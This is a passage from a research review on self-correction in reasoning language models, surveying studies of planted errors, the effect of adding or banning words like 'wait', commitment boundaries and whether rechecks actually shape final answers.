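The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the vector affects what the model does. The vector may control how readily the model objects in general, since positive steering sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject sound solutions. On ordinary MATH-500 problems, positive steering changed the four models' accuracy by only −0.2 to +1.4 points. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined errors the models made themselves. Its probe predicted very well whether a trace was wrong (0.95 on the same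 scale), but steering and three other interventions all failed to fix the errors. The two results are compatible if the vector helps a model correct calculations it can already do.

### Spotting a fault and recovering from it

Planted errors reduce some models' accuracy much more than others'. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered the text, for example by turning 1.5 into 15 or "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5", and the original model continued the solution. In a second version, every model continued the same altered openings, which a different model had written. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved, for five of the seven models.

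| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |

The reasoning models R1 and QwQ recovered most often from errors in their own openings, but Llama and Qwen recovered from more than 40% without reasoning training. Some of their corrections identified the mistake, as when a model wrote that the discount was 30%, not 50%. Silver and colleagues don't report how many did, so we can't distinguish these corrections from fresh solutions in the table.

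A model may also recognise a fault when asked about it but fail to act on it in its own trace. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested R1-derived models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. When asked directly, the large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, though all the models struggled to identify wrong solutions. When the researchers put the same texts at the start of the models' traces, accuracy fell for every kind, by up to 92% of its original level.

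Larger models did not always recover better. When the first tenth of an unrelated trace was inserted into their reasoning, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model in this condition. In 28, the model went on with the unrelated question. Yet 29 of the 30 traces contained at least one "aha moment", in which the model re-examined a step without noticing that it was solving the wrong problem. These may have been real checks, but they could not find that error. In 30 successes, the model noticed the wrong question in 16 traces. In another 9, it returned to the right question only in its answer, much like the silent corrections that Phan and colleagues describe. The other 5 were lucky guesses.

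Models that reason about images have similar trouble. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a "Wrong-Think" test, which started models' traces with a false statement about a picture, such as which side of an object faces the camera. Accuracy fell substantially in five open models trained with reinforcement learning, and it rose again when the researchers added "But I think" after the false statement. But adding a similar phrase after a true statement lowered accuracy. The phrase seems to push the model away from the preceding statement, whether true or false, as we would expect from a verbal habit.

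Many of the right answers in the Wrong-Think test also contradicted the traces before them. In one example, the model chose the correct option although its trace argued for the opposite. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers matched their traces, and two other judges gave similar verdicts (all three agreed on 92–94% of cases in two of the sets). The models that best resisted false openings also contradicted their own traces most often, even in ordinary runs. They may have answered from the picture and made little use of the trace. In a separate test that suppressed the trace, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by 5 or 6 points in the other two. Closed models resisted false openings better and more often acknowledged the misleading text in their traces.

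### Wrong steps and harmless ones

To show that a model is responding to an error, researchers also need to insert something harmless at the same place. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They collected problems that all the models could solve, including 600 in maths, and cut each model's own trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they made one of seven changes, such as adding a correct step written by another model, a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times.

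Most models nearly always recovered from the planted errors. On logic problems, QwQ-32B still got 99.1% right after five wrong steps in a row, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

The researchers also counted sentences that expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. These made up about 15% of sentences in unaltered traces. The share rose after almost every kind of insertion, but least after harmless ones. In one trace, a model responded to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct", gave a reason and carried on. It reconsidered the step but didn't revise it, because its check found no error.

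Trace length shows a similar difference. R1's 14-billion-parameter version wrote about 1% more than in its original trace after a correct inserted step and 10% more after a wrong one. Eight of the nine models wrote more after a wrong step than after a correct one. Both kinds of step came from a different model, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap is better evidence that a model detected the error than a correct final answer is, though length and doubt are only indirect measures of revision.

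In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 open and closed models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, in both correct and altered versions. They tested several kinds of alteration, with 100 problems for each. Arithmetic errors cut accuracy from 95% to 39% in Gemma 3 4B and from 99% to 92% in GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. Differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

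Three of their examples show different responses to a slip:

- GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and built its answer on it.
- Gemini 3 Flash recalculated a wrong result, $89, and called it a typo.
- Mistral Large, given the same wrong $89, began by proposing to review the partial solution for mistakes. It then got everything right without saying what the mistake was.

Mistral Large did not propose this when the partial solution was sound, so in this one case the error seems to have prompted the model to solve the problem again. That would count as detection without content sensitivity, and it shows that re-solving can be a response to an error.

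The same study comes nearest to testing relevance. Adding unnecessary remarks to a sound solution lowered average accuracy only from 97.8% to 97.4%, but the remarks were mostly distractions and could give the answer away. In one problem, the answer is that Rachel is 19, and the added text calls 19 her favourite number. The same text accidentally includes two errors that don't affect the answer. It gives Rachel's age as 19 and Leah's as 15 in 2023, but 22 and 19 two years later. A set of problems with deliberate errors of this kind could have tested relevance properly.

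### Whether planted text is the model's own

One objection to all these experiments is that the model didn't make the mistake itself. If GPT-5 writes "3 + 4 = 6" and another model corrects it, the second model may be checking someone else's work rather than changing its mind. Planted errors may also be unusually easy to catch. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be unlike anything the tested models would write, which could make recovery artificially easy.

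The objection is strongest against Aravindan and Kejriwal, because some of the models' replies refer to "the partial solution" as something the model was given. It is weaker when the text is inside the trace, where nothing labels it as foreign. Even there, a model may be able to detect foreign text. When von Recum and colleagues reworded traces, a probe distinguished them from the originals with up to 99.6% accuracy. Style can also affect recovery. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, QwQ's success rate fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when the opening came from another model, though R1's hardly changed. But when von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's traces, QwQ recovered in 97–99% of cases, whichever model had written the start.

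Models don't always question text they didn't write, either. *RITE* (2026) tested ten models as online-shopping agents and put errors in the results that their software tools returned. When nothing marked the result as faulty, the agents mostly failed to notice, and their task scores fell from 0.72–0.83 to 0.28–0.40. An agent often can't check a tool's result as it can check a sum, so this is weak evidence about how models handle arithmetic errors. But models do seem especially likely to miss their own errors, so their success with planted ones may overstate how well they catch errors in ordinary use.

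Where the planted text stops affects whether a correction would be a change of mind. In Janet's problem it stops at 3 + 4 = 6, and the model itself concludes that 10 eggs remain and that she earns $20. A person who worked out a total from a colleague's wrong figure and then found the mistake would have changed their mind about the total, but not about the figure if they had never checked it before finding the mistake. A model that first concludes $20 and then $18 could likewise have changed its view of the earnings. But if the researchers had planted the $20 too, there would be little reason to think the model ever held that view.

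### The experiment still missing

The table applies the four-part test to these studies.

| Study | Detection | Content | Relevance | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | High, but re-solving would also score highly | No test | No test | Silent corrections leave no written correction to follow |
| Silver and colleagues | Accuracy only | A few examples name the error | No test | No test |
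| Yang and colleagues | "Aha moments" in 29 of 30 failures, with no count for sound traces | Checks often miss the real fault | No test | No test |
| Zhao and colleagues | A doubt phrase hurts after true openings and helps after false ones | No test | No test | Many right answers contradict the trace |
| von Recum and colleagues | More doubt and longer traces after wrong steps than correct ones | A few examples name the error | Irrelevant text, but no planned harmless slips | No test |
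| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Accuracy, with paired examples | One example names the error, one does not | Extra remarks rarely change the answer | No test |

The best-supported claim is that models detect a planted error. The clearest figures are from Kou and colleagues for OLMo-3, though they measured the word "wait" rather than a change of answer. There is much less evidence that models respond to what the error is. Von Recum and colleagues put different kinds of error at the same place in the same trace, but they measured how much doubt followed, not whether the doubt was about the error. Outside reasoning traces, *SecondChance* (2026) found that agents with a recovery plan corrected an unwanted change in 57 of 156 runs but a wrong value in only 2 of 24. This suggests that the kind of error matters, although some errors may simply be harder to repair.

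The missing experiment would replace one error with another and keep everything else the same. Researchers would take a trace the model wrote itself and make all the edits the four-part test calls for. In the pens problem, they would change 54 to 58, move the slip to the subtraction and add a harmless slip. They would run each version many times, along with a sound one, and record whether the model changed its answer and which step it flagged. A model that re-solves the problem would write much the same thing after every version, while one that corrects the error would flag whichever step was wrong. They could also plant two errors at once and alter the corrections the model writes.

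The model would need to give the errors about the same probability, because 58 might provoke a "Wait" just by being more surprising than 54. To achieve this, Silver and colleagues suggest choosing wrong continuations to which the model gives a high probability. The model could easily have made these mistakes itself, so the method would also partly answer the objection that planted errors are not the model's own.

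## What the word "wait" does when it is added or removed

Suppose the pens trace stops at "so 42 are left", and a researcher adds only the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. If the model then works out that 44 are left, the word caused the revision. But "Wait" contains no information about pens or 7 × 8, so it is no reason to think 42 is wrong.

People respond to bare prompts too. A teacher tells a pupil to recheck a sum, and the pupil multiplies again and finds that 7 × 8 is 56. She checked only because the teacher told her to, but she had a reason to change her answer, which was the result she got. A less confident pupil might take the remark as a hint that she is wrong and switch to some other number. Another might say "let me check" out of politeness and copy out the same sum.

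If "wait" prompts the model to use an existing ability to find errors, adding it should help correct wrong answers and leave right ones alone. If it leads the model to change its answer without giving it a reason to, it should make the model abandon right answers too. If it is only decorative, adding or removing it should make no difference.

### Adding "Wait" to prolong a trace

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. When the fine-tuned model began to end its trace, their program blocked the ending and added "Wait". In their illustration, the model counts the letters of "raspberry" one by one, finds two r's and begins to end the trace. After "Wait", it spells the word out again and finds three. It then attributes its first answer to "a quick reading of the word", but the first count had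 skipped one of the two r's near the end. The explanation is too vague to show that the model found the missing letter, and counting again would have been enough to correct the answer.

The method raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, each added twice. "Wait" solved one more AIME problem than "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and it tied with "Hmm" on the other two tests. Making the model continue with no added word lowered its scores on those two tests by about 2.5 points. So a word of this kind seems to help more than extra length alone, but it may not need to be "Wait". The gains levelled off by the sixth addition, and too many additions could send the model into repetitive loops.

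Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tried the method on four other models, using the same 30 problems.

| Model | Right at first | Right after one "Wait" | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| R1, 32 billion | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

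The models often repeated themselves. After a second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 reproduced its previous response word for word 87% of the time. Holton would call this rehearsing an answer, even when the response begins "let's carefully re-check this".

When answers did change, they could change back. In Wu's example, a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, switches to the correct answer after "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after another "Wait", giving the false reason that 9.11 has the larger whole-number part.

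Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that repeated "Waits" first help and then hurt. In one test, a small R1-derived model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. They argue that even the early gain is an illusion, because each "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied and some of them land on the right one by luck. In their simplified mathematical model, answers and rewards both follow bell curves, and the average reward is proportional to

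(1/√s) × exp(−d²/2s)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and s is the sum of their variances. The average reward rises with s until s = d² and then falls. Below that point, more scattered answers can therefore raise the average reward even if the reasoning is no better.

This explains the later fall better than the early rise. The model's first answers were right 82% of the time, so changing answers at random would have spoiled far more answers than it fixed. For accuracy to rise, either the second attempts were better than the first or the model mostly changed answers that were wrong. The original traces were short, so extra working could well have helped.

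### The same error, from the model and from someone else

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a much larger effect. Tsui examined whether models leave errors uncorrected because they can't recognise them or because they don't use the ability they have. In the simplest example, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

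Tsui ran this comparison on 14 open models without reasoning training. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 solutions with mistakes that a language model had made by itself. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − P(right | own error) / P(right | user's error)

A blind-spot score of 0 means the model does equally well in both versions, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97 on the GSM8K problems, so it recovered from errors in its own reply only about 3% as often as from the user's. The average across models was 0.645. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the closed models in a separate test, scored 0.414.

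Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows the share of problems that models got right after an error in their own reply, averaged over the three sets. The last column shows results for the reasoning version of each model.

| Model | No added word | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
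| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about what 1 + 1 is, so the models must already have been able to work out that it is 2. This is good evidence that "Wait" can act as a cue.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the fine-tuning examples. People who write example answers normally remove their mistakes, so the examples rarely contain an error followed by a correction. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no revision markers. In two datasets built from reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of those traces were not about maths, yet the model became better at correcting maths errors, so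 it probably learned to correct itself in general.

Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so solving the problem again would score just as well as finding the mistake. The results also don't show how many right answers "Wait" would change to wrong ones, and the forced second look of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro changed many.

The blind spot may also arise partly because models tend to stop after giving an answer. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has apparently finished. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of whose turn it is. Some of the benefit of "Wait" may therefore come from making the model write more, although in *s1* continuing without an added word didn't help.

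"Wait" doesn't seem to work by making the model treat its answer as someone else's. Tsui found a direction in the activations of two small models that distinguishes their own text from the user's. Steering the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more errors, but adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction.

A cue such as "wait" can only help a model use an ability it already has. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed in ordinary use, and presented them as the user's errors, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have been unable to catch most of the rest.

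### Taking the word away

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for a model to write 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again". The table gives accuracy on three maths competitions without and with the ban.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
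|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

Accuracy hardly dropped, and traces became 13–31% shorter. Each AIME figure covers 150 answers, so a two-point change is three answers. The models still checked their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B rejected a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

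The ban lowered other models' scores more. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating larger ones, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one set of problems.

Other studies disagree about how much the words matter. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging eight such words barely affected the accuracy of a small R1-derived model. Inserting one "wait" also made further "waits" about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions, which suggests that many of them just repeat the first. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) identified words where the model's activations carried unusually high information about the right answer. Banning those words significantly reduced accuracy in maths, while banning other words had little effect.

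Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list of reflection markers and compared the results with bans on random words. The 7-billion-parameter model gained two or three points on three of four problem sets and lost slightly on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost five points on AIME. Banning random words gave lower scores in every comparison, so the markers seem easier to do without than ordinary words. But Yu and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, and these models often need more for hard problems. A ban that shortens traces could therefore raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

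Some models write "wait" far more often than others. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found the word in over 95% of traces from Qwen 3.5 models, 17.6% from Mistral Small 4 and 2.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini figure may be low partly because Google summarizes traces.

The bans show that models can often check their work without announcing it. They don't rule out that the word has an effect in some models, so they are compatible with Tsui's finding that the announcement starts a check in models that would otherwise have stopped.

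### Doubt in other words

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that what matters is whether a model puts its uncertainty into words, and that "Wait" is only the most common way of doing so. They took wrong solutions from two base models, cut them off at various points, and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." Neither phrase identifies the mistake, yet about 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. When solutions were cut off 90% of the way through, almost none recovered without an added phrase. The choice of phrase made little difference.

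As in Tsui's experiment, there were no correct solutions that the phrases could have made wrong. But Kim and colleagues also examined doubts that reasoning models raised on their own when no contradiction was visible. According to GPT-5, which judged the traces, about three in four of these doubts concerned correct working. Kim and colleagues reply that doubts can be useful even if they are often mistaken, because many errors never produce a contradiction that would reveal them. This fits Cariani's view that a trigger for reconsideration has to be imperfect.

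When researchers banned nine words of doubt, including "wait" and "maybe", the performance of two R1-derived models dropped by about 10%. The models sometimes used other phrases instead, such as "hold on" or "on closer look". To remove doubt more thoroughly, the researchers fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written themselves under an instruction not to express doubt. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The instruction also told the model to "proceed directly", so the examples probably contained fewer checks as well as fewer words of doubt, and the loss of checks may explain more of the drop.

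Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. They hold that a model's uncertainty can't influence later steps until the model writes it down. But later steps also draw on the activations from earlier ones, so an unwritten doubt could still affect them. They also offer a proof that occasional expressions of doubt lead a model to the answer, but it assumes that each one reduces uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, which is much of what they need to show. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

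### Whether a bare word can replace a reason

Boggia's *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) compares these phrases to epanorthosis, a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers correct their own words, as in "good, indeed excellent". People, too, can use the language of reconsideration without reconsidering anything. Quintilian observed that pretending to have second thoughts makes a speaker seem less calculating to a judge.

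Boggia argues that "wait, let me reconsider" makes other lines of reasoning more probable, and so can work "even without a mind behind it". On this account, self-correction is reliable only when something concrete supports it, such as a tool's result or a retrieved fact. Tsui's models could correct simple sums without this outside support, although they could check their answers against the question.

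The fact that "wait" changes the probabilities of the words that follow doesn't settle whether a model revises for a reason, because "7 × 8 is 56" changes them too. Only the calculation is evidence against 42. The model revises for a reason if it writes 44 because it has worked out 56, whatever prompted it to check, but not if it abandons 42 merely because corrections usually follow "wait".

Adding "wait" helps most in models that would otherwise have stopped at a mistake they can recognise, and it helps much less in reasoning models that already check their work. The word can also serve different purposes within one trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes "waits" that come before a jump in the probability of the answer, while the model is still exploring, from those that come after it and mostly introduce a double-check. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait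 modulate reasoning patterns*, found that the model's internal activity before the word also influences the kind of reasoning that follows.

The experiments in which a bare word or phrase helped most, those of Tsui and of Kim and colleagues, used only wrong answers. They therefore don't show whether the model found its mistake or just took the word as a hint that its answer was wrong. Testing this would require adding the same word after right answers too.

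## Whether a revision affects the final answer

Reading a trace can't show whether the correction in it led to the final answer, so researchers have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, altering and resampling

Researchers measure the effect of a step in three ways:

- They cut the trace after each sentence and force an answer. If the pens trace gives 42 when it stops before "Wait" and 44 when it stops one sentence later, that sentence changed what the model would say at once.
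- They alter the step, as in the route part of the four-part test, and see whether the answer changes to match.
- They resample. They go back to just before "Wait", let the model write the rest again many times, and compare its final answers with those it gives when the sentence stays.

These methods can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose the model writes "Wait, let me count the pens another way" and would still answer 42 if its reasoning were cut off there. The sentence also has no numbers to alter. But resampling might show that the model reaches 44 far more often with this sentence than without it.

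### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence in three open-weight models. After each cut they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ, using the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary, i\*, is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i\* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

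In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually moved the model most of the way to its answer. This sharpness is more informative than the existence of a boundary, since every trace has a largest rise.

The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B, depending on the problem set, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-14B, a probe trained to detect a settled answer could stop maths traces after about 52% of their tokens, so the boundary came around the midpoint or earlier.

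Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often passed through what the researchers call mid-guesses, which are answers it would have given with some confidence if stopped there but later dropped. On MATH-500 their average likelihood was 0.69. That figure is high partly because a guess counts only if the model's confidence is more than halfway between its level with no trace and its level with the full trace. But two traces of the same problem typically shared most of their mid-guesses (a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets), which would be unlikely if the model were trying numbers at random. So models do move from one fairly confident answer to another. It is less clear whether they had settled on the first, because a forced answer, like Una's in the logic exam, may show only which answer the model was leaning toward.

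After the boundary, the answer hardly changed, but the models kept writing as if it might. In all three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most common markers at the start of sentences both before and after the boundary, so "wait" is a poor sign that the answer might still change. Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, a philosophical term for something that has causes but no effects.

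They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, adding or subtracting up to 5, and checked whether the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in more than the position of the changes. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later working to help it recover. They left the earlier working intact when they altered the later numbers. Even so, with half of the later numbers wrong, the model no longer gave its original answer in 28% of runs, so tampering with the later text can change the answer.

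Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model was right without any reasoning, traces where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5, and traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with 4. The second exclusion matters most here because the remaining traces should mostly end in right answers, and a late recheck of a right answer has nothing to correct.

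### A recheck that finds nothing

When a reasoning model checks an answer that is already correct and keeps it, the final answer would have been the same without the check. This doesn't show that the check was fake. To find that out, you would need a trace that contains an error for the check to catch.

A real recheck of a right answer should leave it unchanged, but an empty routine would too. We therefore can't tell the two apart by the lack of any effect in the actual trace. We have to ask what the recheck would have done if there had been an error, and Fischer and Ravizza ask the same kind of question about actions.

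Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the activations of nine models to estimate when each committed to an answer, and found that the traces often continued long afterwards. In 314 cases with steps after that point, the answer never changed during those steps, and they argue that genuine verification would have produced some revisions. Replacing the text of these steps also left accuracy almost unchanged.

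The more of the 314 answers were wrong, the more strongly a lack of revisions suggests that the model wasn't really checking. If 5% were wrong and a real checker catches 80% of errors, it would have made about 13 revisions, so making none would be strong evidence against real checking. If all the answers were right, we would expect no revisions whether or not the checking was real.

The study is closer to the second case. Li and colleagues measure commitment by the probability a model assigns to the *correct* answer, so most of these steps should come after the model has already got it right. They also define the steps as ones during which that probability barely changes, so a check that overturned an answer would normally have gone into a different category.

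The commitment boundary has a similar problem. If a late check caught an error, the biggest jump in confidence would often come at that check, putting the boundary there. Rechecks after the boundary are therefore mostly the ones that found nothing. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer. It might still adjust the model's confidence or help it answer follow-up questions.

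None of their interventions tests whether a recheck would correct an error. Cutting the trace leaves everything before the recheck unchanged. Altering the later numbers changes the recheck but not the working it checks. Altering the earlier numbers introduces errors, but the model then had to answer before it could write a recheck. The planted-error experiments come closer to testing this, because the model continues freely after the mistake.

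Some rechecks make a difference when there is an error to fix. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections only confirm an answer, but *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looked at checks that explicitly corrected a step. The share of correct steps rose from 64% before these checks to 84% after them. Of the corrected steps, 20% were used to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. These figures come from mapping which statements in a trace build on which. They show that models use their corrections in the written argument, but a model could still have reached its answer some other way.

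### Scoring each step

A better test would put an error in front of a recheck. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, partly do this with their True-Thinking Score, or TTS. They measure how likely the model is to give its original final answer, y, if it must answer immediately after a step. They do so with the step intact and with it altered, first when the earlier text is sound and then when it is altered as well:

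N = P(y | sound context, sound step) − P(y | sound context, altered step)

S = P(y | altered context, sound step) − P(y | altered context, altered step)

TTS = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is right. S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the text before it is wrong. The researchers alter a sentence by raising or lowering its numbers by up to 3. If the step they are testing has no numbers, they delete it.

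Suppose a trace reads "7 × 8 = 56, so 44 are left. Let me check: 7 × 8 is 56, and 56 − 12 is 44." The check is the step to score. These probabilities of answering 44 are invented.

| First sentence | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (56, 44) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Altered (57, 45) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is ½ × (0.08 + 0.50) = 0.29. The check prevents a wrong answer when the first sentence is wrong, but someone who tested only the sound trace would conclude that it hardly mattered.

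Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problem set, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace about an octagon, the model calculates a side of 4.142 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute", recalculates with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this recheck scored below 0.005.

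In one example, a model wrote a correct check, and the researchers then altered the numbers before it and asked for an answer. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. In another example, the model followed its check and recovered the right answer. When the researchers steered the activations over ignored checks of this kind, the model got the right answer in up to about 51% of cases, so those checks contained information that it could have used.

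This fails the route part of the four-part test, because the trace contained the correct working but the answer didn't come from it. It is not quite a failure to detect an error, because the model wrote its check while the earlier numbers were still right, and the researchers kept that wording after they changed the numbers. If the model had written the check after the change, it might have detected and reported the mismatch.

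A step can also score low even if it matters to the answer. In the altered context, a model might ignore the whole trace and work out the answer from the question, so its confidence would stay high whatever the check contained. And because the model must answer straight after the step, the score misses any effect through later sentences. For example, "Let me count the pens another way" would score close to zero even if it led the model to the right method.

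The score does identify steps that a model can do without. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, and the model kept most of its accuracy when answering from the rest. But a genuine check that finds no error could also be deleted without harming the answer.

### Models that copy the last stated answer

Altering a trace often changes the answer it states as well as the working, which can make the working seem to matter more than it does. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Garcia put errors in the last third of worked GSM8K solutions, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the closing line, "The answer is X", and repeated the test, the errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original drop had come from corrupting the line that the model took its answer from.

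Garcia also paired correct and incorrect working with correct and incorrect closing lines. The table shows how often the same model gave the correct answer for each pairing.

| | Right closing line | Wrong closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Right working | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong working | 95% | 2% |

The closing line mattered far more than the working. In a separate test with right working and a wrong closing line, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer in 63% of cases, and three models with about 7 billion parameters did so in 98–100%. Qwen3-8B did so in 73%, Qwen3-14B in 48%, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. The wording of the test varied, and Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in only 59% of cases with a milder version, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general decline with size. Models also copied wrong closing lines from their own solutions, which Qwen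 2.5-3B did in 69% of cases.

The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

These models needed their reasoning to reach an answer. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B after the first step of their own reasoning, they could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems they would eventually get right. But when given a finished solution, they mostly took the answer from its last line.

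This seems to conflict with the silent corrections that Phan and colleagues found in R1-derived models. The answer format probably explains part of the difference, since those models wrote out a worked solution for the user and could redo the calculation.

For the pens trace, the result means a revision can affect the final answer just by coming last. A model that copies the last number in the trace will answer 44 after "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so 44 are left" and 46 after "Wait, so 46 are left." Both revisions determine the answer, but the second gives no reason for the change. An effect on the answer is therefore not enough to show that a model revised for a reason, and a check may be genuine even if it has no effect on the answer.

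The same confound could affect True-Thinking Scores. When Zhao and colleagues alter the text before a check, they also alter any answers stated there, and a model that ignores a correct check may be copying one of those altered answers. A check may also score high because the model copies the number in its last few words. The route test therefore has to change 56 to 57 *before* the model writes its new total. If "so 44 are left" stayed in place, the model could answer 44 by copying it.

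The confound should matter less for large models, at least on school maths problems, because Qwen 2.5-32B almost never followed a wrong closing line. Garcia's tests also used solutions with an explicit answer line, which many reasoning traces lack.

### Letting the model write the rest again

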